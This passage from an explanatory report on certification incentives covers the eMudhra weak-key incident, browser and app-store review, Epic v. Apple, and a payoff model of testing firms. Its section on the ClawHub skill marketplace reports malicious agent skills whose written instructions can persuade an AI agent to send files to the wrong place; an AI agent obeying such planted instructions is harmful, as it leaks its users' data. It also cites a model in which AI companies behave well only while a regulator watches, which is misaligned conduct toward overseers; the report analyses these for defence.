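On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Each key should have been a random number with about 10^115 possible values, but eMudhra had generated keys with only 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight, one of which was the number 4, on a laptop in less than a second.

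According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same evening, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Removing eMudhra's root certificate would not have been enough, because another authority, Sectigo, had also signed the eight intermediates with its own root. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which stopped it from trusting the intermediates through either root.

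The keys had been exposed since April 2025, and the weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040. The logs held no website certificates signed with the keys, which is strong evidence that nobody used them against Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, since those browsers demand log receipts. It is not evidence about other software. Programs such as curl and Python typically use a list of authorities stored on disk, and by default check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. The furniture retailer's purchasing software, which looks up Docket without a person watching, may well be one of these programs. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig (2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*) that most organizations have no inventory of where such lists are.

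eMudhra announced on 22 October that it was leaving the website certificate business, which brought in about 1 percent of its revenue. Chrome removed one of its roots. It then stopped accepting certificates under the other if their first log receipt was dated after 16 November, because eMudhra had not satisfied Google that its other keys were safe (Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026)).

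### What the paid audits had reported

eMudhra said its weak keys had survived two independent audits. It blamed one step of the ceremony, the scripted procedure in which staff generate keys. An audit can easily miss a fault of that kind. The auditors' opinion on an earlier set of eMudhra root keys, which emSign, its certificate brand, published, confirmed that staff had performed every procedure in the script under the proper controls. An auditor who checks that people followed a script will pass a faulty script. Trying the 255 smallest keys would have taken less than a second.

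Some audits had a more obvious weakness. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre (NIC), another authority, issued unauthorized certificates for Google's addresses. The PKI Consortium (2014), an industry body, pointed out that NIC belonged to the same government department as the regulator that approved its auditor. The auditor had described the Indian guidelines as "equivalent to WebTrust 1.0", the accountants' standard for certificate authorities, but gave too little detail for others to confirm the claim.

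These cases can't show how often audits fail, because an audit that made an authority fix its systems in time would leave no scandal to study. But outsiders found problems that auditors had missed, through a user's report at DigiNotar, a search of the logs at Symantec and an independent researcher's work at eMudhra, and none of this required the authority's consent. In June 2025 Sectigo, a competitor, also reported that eMudhra had signed some of its revocation lists with the wrong keys, and Mozilla's file on the weak keys now cross-references that fault. Sectigo gains when a competitor looks careless, but anyone could check its report.

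### An authority too large to remove quickly

| Authority | How much depended on it | How long removal took |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A small share of the web, but many Dutch government services | Days |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | More than 30 percent of valid certificates in 2015 | 19 months from proposal to full block |
| Entrust, 2024 | A large commercial customer base | 4½ months until the block on new certificates; old ones ran until they expired |
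| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Mostly national customers | 2 months until the block on new certificates |
| eMudhra, 2026 | About 30,000 certificates to replace, by its first estimate | 3 hours to block the weak keys in Firefox; a month until the block on new certificates under its remaining root |

Size only partly explains the differences. DigiNotar and eMudhra had lost control of keys or certificates, which made delay dangerous, while the case against Entrust was based on its conduct. The three-hour block also caused unusually little disruption, since no website seems to have been using the weak keys. The 30,000 certificates reported in EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) needed more time.

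Symantec is the clearest case of browsers giving an authority more time because of its size. An immediate block would have put warnings on a large part of the web. A browser that acted alone would have seemed broken next to its competitors, and some of its users would have switched. Even after more than a year's notice, Mozilla postponed its final block from October to December 2018 because more than 1 percent of the top million websites still had Symantec certificates. An authority of that size could therefore expect many months of continued business after a fault that would have immediately put a small one out of business, which gives it less reason to be careful.

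Expiry dates reduce the problem. If browsers refuse new certificates and let the old ones run out, the share still in use after t days is about

1 − t/L,

where L is the lifetime of a certificate and the authority issued them at a steady rate. With a lifetime of 398 days, 77 percent would remain after 90 days. The industry has agreed to cut the limit to 47 days from March 2029, after which none would. Short lifetimes make removal gentler for websites too, since a site that already replaces its certificate every month or so can get the next one elsewhere.

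### The power of browser makers

Authorities object that they have replaced one kind of dependence with another. Chrome handles about two-thirds of web browsing, so no authority can do without its approval. Google will accept at most two active roots per authority from 15 September 2027, and DigiCert, one of the largest, is already moving its customers to new roots to comply. In March 2027, Chrome will also start showing warnings on sites that depend on certain authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys (Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*).

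No independent body hears appeals. When Google removed Entrust, Dickson (2024) wrote for the Chrome team in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that the decision was "firm". Governments also have an interest in these decisions. India's technology ministry defended eMudhra, one of very few Indian authorities that the browsers accepted. A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognize certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Mozilla and many security researchers opposed it because it weakens the browsers' power to remove a bad authority.

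Browser makers' power over certificate authorities has some limits. Dickson told Entrust that it could regain Google's trust by showing real change. Anyone can file a complaint on Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*, and authorities must answer in public, so outsiders can compare the evidence with the decision. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* says that comments from authorities changed an earlier plan to limit how long a root could stay on the list. Users and companies can also add an authority back on their own computers. That helps a bank whose staff use an internal site, but not a shop that would have to ask each customer to change a setting.

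Google's double role is harder to defend. Google Trust Services issues free certificates, while Google decides through Chrome's root store which competing authorities the browser trusts. When Chrome removes an authority, that authority's customers have to look for another, and Google's is one of the options. Google also runs some of the public logs, and until 2022 Chrome required at least one receipt from a Google log.

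The removals so far don't look like an attempt to win customers for Google. DigiCert got Symantec's business, and Sectigo bought Entrust's in 2025. Google Trust Services also needs a place in the root stores of Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, any of which could remove it. But most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, and Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year for the same position in Safari, so either company might hesitate to remove it. Mozilla's incident files are public, so a researcher could check for favoritism by comparing how Chrome responded to similar faults, reported equally late, at Google Trust Services and at other authorities.

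## App stores: one owner that reviews, lists and competes

App store owners have a double role like Google's in website certificates, but with far more money at stake. Apple reviews every iPhone app, keeps the list from which most iPhone owners install apps, takes a share of many apps' sales, and offers its own apps. Google does much the same with Google Play, although Android phones also accept apps from other sources.

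### From submission to removal

Suppose Harrow writes a phone app that lets shop managers watch Docket's decisions, and submits it to Apple with a description and screenshots. Apple's software scans it for known malware, signs of fraud and close copying of other apps. A human reviewer checks that the app does what its description claims and asks only for the access it needs, so a tic-tac-toe game that requested health data would fail. If Apple rejects the app, Harrow can revise and resubmit it. Apple also reviews updates. It can later remove the app or close Harrow's account, and Harrow can appeal only to Apple.

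Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, adds human review, and checks apps again after publication. Play Protect, a separate program on the phone, scans apps from any source.

Harrow pays for a developer account but not for each review, and it can't choose its reviewer. So an iPhone developer can't shop around for a lenient reviewer or threaten to take its fee elsewhere, as the banks that arranged CDOs could.

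Apple and Google both publish yearly totals. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), and from Google's review of the year.

| | Apple App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Rejected or blocked | 2,093,244 submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
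| Listed apps removed | 166,899 | Not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |
| False ratings and reviews blocked | Nearly 195 million | 160 million |

The two columns aren't quite comparable because Apple counts submissions, and a developer may submit one app several times. Apple rejected 23 percent of submissions and later approved 387,087 that it had first turned down. In 2024 it rejected about a quarter of 7.7 million submissions and removed 82,509 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*. Removals doubled in 2025, but 72,271 of them were part of a cleanup of outdated apps, and another 90,608 were for fraud.

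Google, by contrast, blocked fewer apps in 2025 (1.75 million) than in 2024 (2.36 million) or 2023 (2.28 million), heise online reported. Google says this is because its defenses discourage bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the total would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad apps.

Neither company's totals measure how rigorous its reviews are, because a rejection may be wrong. Testifying in the lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple, Apple's former head of App Review put the 2015 error rate at about 15 percent, but that figure doesn't separate wrongly approved apps from wrongly rejected ones. The trial judge found that Apple had only 500 human reviewers. If it still had 500, each would have handled about 18,200 submissions in 2025, or 73 per working day, which leaves less than seven minutes per submission. Apple may have hired more reviewers since, and software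 does part of the work.

Developers appealed 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6 percent. Apple says the rate is low because most of these apps were illegal or fraudulent. It could also be low if Apple were reluctant to admit mistakes, and nobody outside Apple has checked a sample of the rejected appeals.

### What the owner gains from a strict or a lenient review

The owner's commission gives it a reason to be lenient with apps that sell well. Apple's standard rate in the United States is 30 percent of digital sales made inside an app, with a lower rate for small developers. Suppose an app takes $1 million a year from people who didn't realize they had subscribed. Apple would receive $300,000, which is too little to make a company of its size overrule a reviewer. But if a larger review team caught 100 more such apps a year, Apple would lose $30 million in commission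 and have to pay the extra reviewers. The commission is more likely to influence how much Apple spends on review than how it judges any one app.

The trial judge found evidence consistent with this. The App Store's operating margins had exceeded 75 percent for years, yet Apple had been slow to hire reviewers or adopt automated tools. The judge attributed the low investment to a lack of competition.

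The commission also makes Apple strict about things that have little to do with safety. Reviewers enforce the rules on how apps take payment as well as the rules on malware. In 2025, Apple cited its "Business" guidelines, which include the payment rules, in 283,820 rejections, and its "Safety" guidelines in 151,159. (Privacy violations fall mostly under a third heading, "Legal", so these two numbers understate how much review protects users.)

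Apple's own apps give it a reason to be too strict with competing apps. Philip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, accused Apple of using review as a weapon against competitors and gave the rejection of Google Voice as an example. The judge thought this evidence weak, partly because Shoemaker conceded that Google Voice was the first app of its kind and that Apple hadn't known how to respond. Favoritism would be hard to prove anyway, because a reviewer who delays a competitor's app can usually cite a guideline.

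Apple has sold ads in App Store search results since 2016. A developer may have to buy one to appear above competitors that advertise in searches for its name. Apple sells no ads for apps it has removed. The judge called these ads a mixed blessing at best.

Apple has a stronger reputational reason to review apps rigorously than an ordinary registry owner would, because it also sells the phone. In Apple's surveys, between 50 and 62 percent of iPhone users in most countries said security and privacy were important in their decision to buy. Like browser makers, Apple can lose users if its list is bad. But buyers can react only to failures they hear about. Widespread malware would make the news, while someone who pays $5 a week for a useless app may never notice, or may blame the app's maker rather than Apple.

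### What gets past review

In June 2021 the Washington Post examined the App Store's 1,000 highest-earning apps and judged 18 of them to be scams. The market research firm Appfigures estimated that customers had paid those apps $48 million. At commissions of 15 to 30 percent, Apple would have received between $7 million and $14 million of that money. Some of the apps told users that their phones had a virus, and one charged a weekly fee for reading QR codes, which the iPhone's camera does for free. This sample can't be used to estimate the scam rate for the whole store, because apps that overcharge people are probably overrepresented among top earners. But the finding shows that Apple's review missed some of the apps that should have been easiest to find.

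In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Google Play and the App Store for apps that can make fake nude pictures of real people. It tested the apps on computer-generated images of women and reported 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Google and Apple then took down dozens of them. The group had used ordinary search terms that the stores' own staff could have tried. Deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple's reviewers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

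App review is weakest against apps that change after approval. Apple reports that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as games or simple tools and then became fraudulent. Docket's certificate has the same weakness, because what it covers can change after it is issued.

There is, however, good evidence that review keeps out a great deal of abuse. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), studied 12 million Android devices that ran a security company's software. Google Play supplied 87 percent of all installations but only 67 percent of the unwanted ones, a category that includes malware and intrusive advertising programs. Other app stores supplied 5.7 percent of installations and more than 10 percent of the unwanted ones. An installation from another store was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.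 Part of that difference may come from the users, since people who look for pirated games will find more malware. Google Play was still the source of most unwanted installations because it supplied most installations overall.

### Whether safety needs a single store

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its rules that iPhone apps could come only from the App Store and had to use Apple's payment system for digital goods. Apple argued that controlling distribution keeps users safe. Epic answered that Apple could check apps without controlling where people get them, and cited Apple's own Mac computers as an example.

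Mac users can install programs from anywhere. A developer can send a program to Apple, which scans it for malware, a process called notarization. If the program passes, users can install it without a warning. Notarization separates the security check from the store listing, so a program that passes Apple's scan can be listed in someone else's store or in none.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in 2021 that Apple's rules harmed competition but also improved security. Much of the harm on phones comes from apps that pose as something else and trick people into granting access. A human reviewer can catch these by comparing the app with its description, while automated scans often miss them. She was less persuaded by Apple's claim that Macs have a malware problem. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had said in a deposition that he had no data comparing Macs and iPhones, and she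 suspected him of exaggerating at trial.

In 2023 the federal appeals court upheld most of that judgment in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* To win, Epic had to prove that its alternative would be "virtually as effective" as Apple's rules without costing significantly more. Mac notarization failed that test because it includes no human review, and Epic never made clear whether its version for phones would include it. The American Antitrust Institute complained in *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* that the standard was so demanding that it ruled out a system Apple already used on its computers.

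The courts therefore found only that Epic had not proved that review can be safe without a single store, not that safe review requires one. The judge thought that a competing store might review apps more strictly than Apple does, and that Apple could certify whole stores instead of single apps. No court has ruled on a system in which Apple keeps human review and gives up exclusive distribution, but the European Union has had such a system since 2024.

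### A fee that closed the door again

Epic did win one point, and in 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers add links to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of a user tapping one. Handling a payment costs a developer more than 3 percent, as Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds Ruling in Epic v. Apple* explains, so linking out cost more than Apple's 30 percent commission. If the payment firm took 3.5 percent, the developer would keep $6.95 of a $10 purchase through a link and $7.00 through Apple.

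In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on linked purchases. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions went too far. It said Apple could recover costs that were genuinely and reasonably necessary, once the trial court approved a rate.

Apple proposed fees of 15, 10 and 5 percent on linked purchases in August 2026, depending on the kind of app, and Epic argues that Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero. The trial court has not set a rate, so American developers pay nothing on these purchases for now. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal and will hear arguments on 11 January 2027, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). In late November, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the court to uphold the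 contempt ruling, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

The Supreme Court will consider whether a judge can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order that never mentioned the conduct. It will not decide whether review needs exclusive control. Apple's 27 percent commission shows why a rule that opens up a registry should also address price. The order gave developers access without limiting what Apple could charge, so it changed almost nothing, and a court took more than a year to correct that.

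### Notarization on European iPhones

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission named Apple as one in September 2023, and since 2024 the act has required Apple to let Europeans install apps from other stores. In July 2026, Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status for the iPhone's operating system and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026).

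Here too, Apple's fees mattered as much as its rules. Apps on Apple's new terms owed €0.50 for each first installation in a year above 1 million. Under the original version of those terms, an app with little income that 3 million people installed would have owed €1 million. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers elsewhere. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes a pattern in which each concession came with new terms that helped Apple keep its position.

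The latest terms took effect on 1 October 2026. Apple (2026) replaced the installation fee with a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store, compared with a standard 26 percent inside it. An app with 3 million installations and €200,000 in sales would now owe €10,000. More companies can now open a store, such as those that are publicly traded or have passed a financial audit. The Commission welcomed the changes and said it would monitor how Apple applies them.

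Apple still requires notarization for every app, wherever people get it. On iPhones, this involves more than the scan used on Macs. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes automated checks and human review. These assess whether an app works, matches its description, is free of known malware, and avoids physical danger and secret data collection. Apps in Apple's own store must also meet its rules on content and payment. A competing store can therefore list an app that Apple's store would refuse for its content, but Apple still checks that app for malware.

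Apple has a sensible reason for keeping the check. An app that comes straight from a website has no store owner responsible for it, so a bad one could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed. But the check also lets Apple decide whether its competitors' products may run at all. The FSFE (2025), which campaigns for free software, objects that the process is closed and leaves other stores without control over what they offer.

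Riley Testut, who founded the competing store AltStore, had told the Commission that he trusted Apple to run notarization. He changed his mind in June 2024. In a post that Reece (2024) quoted, he accused Apple of using notarization to delay AltStore's apps and to decide "on a case-by-case basis how to undermine each release". This is one competitor's account, though he had previously trusted Apple.

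A year later, Apple revoked the right of iTorrent, a file-sharing app, to appear in other stores. iDrop News' *Think EU App Stores Break Apple's Control?* pointed out that Apple's rule against such apps is not among its rules for notarization. Apple attributed the decision to government sanctions, which may be the whole explanation, but users found that they could no longer download the app weeks before anyone outside Apple knew why.

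In October 2025, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, asked the Commission to investigate notarization, which the Commission had left open as a possible subject. Apple's transparency report has no figures on how many apps it refuses to notarize, how long the checks take, or how often notarized apps turn out to be harmful. With these figures for both notarization and App Store review, researchers could measure how much safety the stricter App Store review adds. Apple does publish data on EU complaints about restricted apps and closed accounts. It received 48 in the year to July 2025 and took about four days on average to handle them (Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*).

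Google is moving toward a similar arrangement on Android. It plans to verify the identity of developers who distribute apps outside Google Play, so that a banned developer can't come back under another name. This check is much narrower than notarization and requires less judgment, but Google would run it for its competitors' stores as well as its own.

### Browser extensions

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many of them can read every page the user opens. Google reviews the extensions in its Chrome Web Store but takes no commission on them, so it lacks one of the pressures Apple faces. It still has a conflict of interest, because some of the most popular extensions block advertisements and Google makes most of its money from advertising. Its newer technical rules for extensions limit what ad blockers can do. Google defends the rules as a gain in security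 and privacy, which is partly true. When a strict rule serves both users and the store's owner, nobody can tell from the rule alone which reason mattered more.

The main problem on the Chrome Web Store, as on the iPhone, is changes made after approval. In December 2024 attackers got into the store account of Cyberhaven, a security company, and published an altered version of its extension. It passed Google's review, reached users automatically and stayed up for about a day. Google later gave developers the option to require that every update be signed with a key only they hold, so that a thief with access to the account alone could not publish one.

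Other extensions were made malicious by their own owners. Koi Security reported in December 2025 that one group had reached 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users, in part through extensions that behaved well for years, earned Google's marks of approval, and then changed in an update. Koi sells protection against such extensions, so it benefits from alarm, but others could inspect the code. The earlier approval made the changed versions more dangerous because it gave users a reason to trust them.

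### Marketplaces for agent skills

An AI agent can gain new abilities from a skill, a bundle of instructions and code that somebody else wrote. The agent follows those instructions with whatever access its user has given it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. At first ClawHub did almost no checking, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

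In February 2026 Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (about 12 percent) malicious. It traced 335 of those to a single campaign that tricked people into installing software that stole their passwords. Nobody had the job of checking skills on ClawHub. ClawHub charged no commission and sold no competing skills, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the failure.

OpenClaw responded within days. Users could report a skill, and ClawHub hid those that several people had reported. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to scan every skill, block malicious ones, put warnings on suspicious ones and rescan the rest daily. VirusTotal takes no money from the people who write skills. But malware scanners look mainly for harmful code, and a skill can also do damage through written instructions that persuade an agent to send a file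 to the wrong place. OpenClaw warned users that some of these skills would get past the scans.

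## What happens to rigor when one firm does all three

TRUSTe came close to earning money from verdicts, repairs and the list at once, but nobody has measured how each source of income affected its verdicts. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how the three would interact. It can show the direction of a firm's incentive and how easily that changes, but not how often real firms act on it.

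### The assumptions

Suppose one firm tests Docket, repairs it and keeps the registry that shops consult. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Profit from testing, if the client renews | 40 |
| G | Profit from the client's registry entry | 20 |
| R | Profit from a repair | 30 |
| q | Chance that a client leaves after failing | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that someone exposes a false pass | 0.05 |
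| L | Cost of that exposure to the firm | 500 |

The firm cares only about profit and knows whether Docket meets the criteria. If a client leaves, the firm loses both the testing fee and the listing fee.

### The first test

Take first a firm that keeps the registry but sells no repairs, and a Docket that breaches the criteria. Passing it pays

F + G − pL = 40 + 20 − 25 = 35,

and failing it pays

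(1 − q)(F + G) = 0.5 × 60 = 30.

So the firm passes Docket. Without the registry income, passing would pay 15 and failing 20, so the firm would fail it. The registry matters here only because the firm now loses two sources of income if the client is unhappy. If the chance of exposure rises to 0.10, passing pays 10 and the firm fails Docket again.

A firm fails a bad product when the expected cost of exposure, pL, exceeds the expected loss of income, q(F + G). This requires a chance of exposure above 4 percent for a firm that only tests and above 6 percent for one that also keeps the registry.

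If the firm also sells repairs, and 80 percent of clients that fail buy one and stay, then failing the bad Docket earns the firm at least 58, even if none of the repairs work and the firm certifies the product anyway. An immediate pass would earn it 35, so repair income gives the firm a reason to make the first test strict.

It can also make the test too strict. A sound Docket that passes honestly brings in 60, with no risk of exposure. If the firm invents a fault, and a client that refuses the repair always leaves, it can expect

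0.8 × (40 + 20 + 30) = 72.

The false alarm is slightly more profitable. It would not be if fewer than two-thirds of clients bought the repair, or if the profit on a repair were below 15.

### The retest

Suppose Docket was faulty and the firm's repair didn't work. Passing it pays the firm 35, as before. If the firm fails Docket, it loses the client half the time and has to refund the repair, so its expected payoff is 30 − 30 = 0. A 0.10 chance of exposure was enough to correct the first test, but here passing Docket would still pay 10, compared with 0 for failing it.

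The table gives, for each kind of firm, the chance of exposure above which it would fail a product that breaches the criteria. In the first two rows, somebody else did the repair.

| The firm's sources of income | First test | Retest after a failed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 4% | 4% |
| Testing and registry | 6% | 6% |
| Testing and repair | 0% | 10% |
| All three | 0% | 12% |

Selling the repair is enough to make the retest lax, and owning the registry makes it slightly worse. Much of the effect comes from the refund the firm owes when a repair doesn't work. Without the refund, the 12 percent would fall to 6. But Harrow would be foolish to sign a contract without one, so the guarantee that protects Harrow also gives the firm a reason to mislead the shops.

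### Smog checks in California

California has had something like this arrangement for decades. Most cars more than eight years old need an emissions certificate every two years, and private stations do the tests. Some stations are allowed only to test, while others also repair. The state also runs a voluntary roadside survey, in which police officers pick cars at random and state inspectors test them, to provide a check that the stations don't control.

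The roadside results are the best evidence of lax retests. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) found that 65 percent of cars that had failed a smog check and then received a certificate failed at the roadside within a year, compared with 14 percent of cars that had passed the first time. The 65 percent is based on only 125 cars, and the figure for the previous two years was 30 percent of 345 cars. The bureau attributes the swing to small samples, but chance would usually move a share based on 125 cars by about 8 points either way, so the mix of cars probably changed too. An earlier survey, covering 2000 to 2006 and reported in the Los Angeles Times' *'Widespread fraud' in California's smog test program*, put the roadside failure rate for retested cars at 59 percent.

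Some of these failures are innocent. A car that has failed once is probably in worse condition than one that hasn't, and may break down again after a proper repair. Wenzel (2001) points out that one car's emissions can vary so much that it fails a test and then passes the retest without any repair. Docket could likewise fail the 100-request test and then pass a retest without being changed.

These figures combine both kinds of station. *Smog Check Station Performance Analysis* (Klausmeier, Kishan and colleagues, 2000) separated them, using roadside tests from 1997 to 1999 to compare cars that were about to fail a smog check with cars that had failed and since passed. Hydrocarbon emissions were 62 percent lower in the second group at test-only stations, but only 29 percent lower at stations that also did repairs. For nitrogen oxides, the differences were 38 and 16 percent. Repair stations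 may have passed cars they should have failed, or mechanics may do better work when another station will check it. Either would be a reason to have someone else do the retest.

Not everyone accepted that car emissions testing had to be separate from repair. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave states only half credit for tests at repair stations, because a station might pass a regular customer's car or one it had already repaired, until Congress abolished this automatic discount in 1995. GAO's *Limited New Data on Inspection and Maintenance Program's Effectiveness* (1996) reviewed the research on the discount. A 1994 RAND study found no empirical evidence that separation was necessary, though the EPA disputed its methods, and the three studies that compared the two systems directly reached no consensus.

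The later results of Klausmeier and colleagues favor separating testing from repair, but they also show that repair stations differed widely and that a garage could sell repairs and still test honestly. Among cars built from 1980 to 1986, those certified by the strictest quarter of repair stations had average hydrocarbon readings of 72 parts per million, close to the 67 at test-only stations. The average for the most lenient quarter was 108.

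#### Where the model fits badly

In the first test of the model, California's repair stations failed too few cars, although the model predicts that stations selling repairs will fail too many. When a car had exceeded the emissions limits at the roadside and then went for its smog check, test-only stations were about twice as likely as repair stations to fail it.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, used data from 1992, when nearly any garage could both inspect and repair cars. He found that inspectors helped cars pass even though their employers would have earned money by repairing them. This cut the share that failed from about 40 percent to about 20. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profit, so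 the garage would lose money unless the repair earned more than that.

Drivers want the certificate and gain almost nothing from cleaner exhaust, so they resent the repair and can easily go elsewhere next time. The exception Hubbard found fits this explanation. New-car dealers were not lenient with recent models whose repairs were under warranty, since the driver didn't have to pay.

If Docket's mistakes fall on shoppers who never complain, Harrow wants only the certificate, and its assessor has a reason to find nothing, like a garage inspecting a car for a driver who just wants a pass. If the mistakes drive customers away, Harrow will listen to a firm that offers to fix them, and that firm could report faults that don't exist. A buyer should therefore worry more about false passes when the fault doesn't hurt the maker.

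#### The earlier cases

The higher grades that Baghai and Becker found for consulting clients fit the model, because an agency that sells both ratings and consulting has more to lose when a client leaves. TRUSTe's reluctance to remove members fits too, although its record doesn't show how much of this came from running the registry and how much from the fees. Repair income makes a firm's first test strict only if clients pay for repairs after they fail. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's clients paid for preparation and audit in one package before anyone tested anything, so finding faults would have brought in no extra money.

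### Changing the assumptions

If exposure costs 1,000 instead of 500, the firm with a registry but no repairs fails the bad product on its first test. The firm that sold the repair still passes it at the retest, because passing it is worth 10 and failing it is worth 0. It would fail the product only if exposure cost more than 1,200. Exposure is also costly only if the firm has a reputation to lose, and even a good reputation may not restrain it. In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency that depends mainly on complex products always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

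An economist writing for VoxEU argues that worrying about reputation is different from worrying about reliability. Suppose the firm discovers that it certified Docket by mistake and must decide whether to delist it. Admitting the mistake might cost 40 percent of L, since people forgive a confession more readily than a cover-up, while staying silent costs 5 percent of L on average. Silence costs less however large L is, so a well-known firm has no more reason to admit the mistake than an obscure one.

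Most assessors would dislike signing a false verdict. If that dislike is worth more than 5 to the firm, it stops the false pass on the first test, and if it is worth more than 12, it also stops the false alarm. To stop a false verdict at the retest, it would have to be worth more than 35. The retest is also when staff are least likely to think they are doing anything wrong, since they may honestly believe their own repair worked.

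It helps if testers don't share in the profit. Hubbard's earlier work found that cars failed inspection much more often at chains such as Sears than at independent garages, and more often at firms with many inspectors, where each inspector gains little from a returning customer. But good testers also need a budget for finding faults. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of private AI regulators, AI companies behave well when a capable regulator is watching. The regulator therefore catches nobody, learns to stop paying for better detection, and then gives a false impression of safety.

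If shops noticed that a retest covered only the two known faults, the chance of exposure might rise from 5 percent to 15. Passing a failed repair would then be worth −15 to the firm and failing it 0, so the firm would fail it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, AI companies and regulators together, and finds that users can come to rely on good regulation only if they can tell regulators that do the job properly from those that cut corners. But few buyers read SOC 2 reports that closely, and a shop wouldn't discover a false alarm by reading Docket's report. Harrow would need a second opinion to do that. If second opinions gave an invented fault a 5 percent chance of costing the firm 500, the false alarm would be worth 47 to the firm and the honest pass 60.

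If the firm also insures Docket, it might have to pay when Docket does harm, whether or not anyone blames the certificate. If an unrepaired fault led to claims averaging 80, passing it would earn the firm 35 − 80 = −45, so the firm would fail its own repair. Of these changes, only insurance corrects the retest without relying on someone to notice the mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says insurers have strong financial reasons to measure risk accurately, but warns that there is little evidence on payment models built around them. A firm that bore only a tenth of the claims, however, would still earn 35 − 8 = 27 by passing the repair. AIUC, which earns commission while a licensed insurer pays the claims, is probably closer to this case.

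British housebuilding has for decades had an assessor that also insures, the National House Building Council (NHBC). It registers builders, writes the technical standards they must meet and insures the homes they sell. NHBC told Parliament that it also inspects building sites, has no shareholders, and covers 70 to 80 percent of new homes in the UK with its ten-year warranty.

Because NHBC bears the losses, it has a reason to catch faults early, but it might also have a reason not to admit faults in buildings it has already approved. The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire heard that NHBC kept accepting a combustible insulation in buildings over 18 meters tall after learning that the product's fire test was limited. Building's *NHBC denies allowing use of Kingspan insulation to avoid 'barrage of claims'* reports that NHBC denied doing so to avoid claims. Whatever NHBC's motive was, an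 insurer that would gain by disclosing a problem with one policy may not gain when the problem affects thousands.

### The case for one firm

The model provides an argument for adding repairs to a firm that already tests and keeps the registry. Suppose 100 clients have products that breach the criteria, and 70 percent of repairs work. At a 5 percent chance of exposure, a firm with a registry but no repair business passes all 100 on the first test. A firm with all three roles fails them and sells 80 repairs. Of these, 56 work and 24 don't, but the firm passes those 24 products anyway. Its registry would therefore contain 24 bad products instead of 100. A firm that only tested would pass none of them, apart from chance errors, but a critic of integration has to compare the integrated firm with alternatives that actually exist.

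Using one firm is also faster, because the client doesn't have to wait for a second. If this saves 30 days, Docket makes 1,000 refund decisions a day, and a successful repair cuts its error rate from 3 percent to 1, the time saved prevents 600 wrong decisions. But a failed repair that stays certified for a year leads to about 7,300. Integration therefore prevents more wrong decisions than it causes if fewer than about one repair in 13 fails but is certified anyway. The firm's customers might reasonably accept that risk for a small chatbot but not for an agent that handles medical records.

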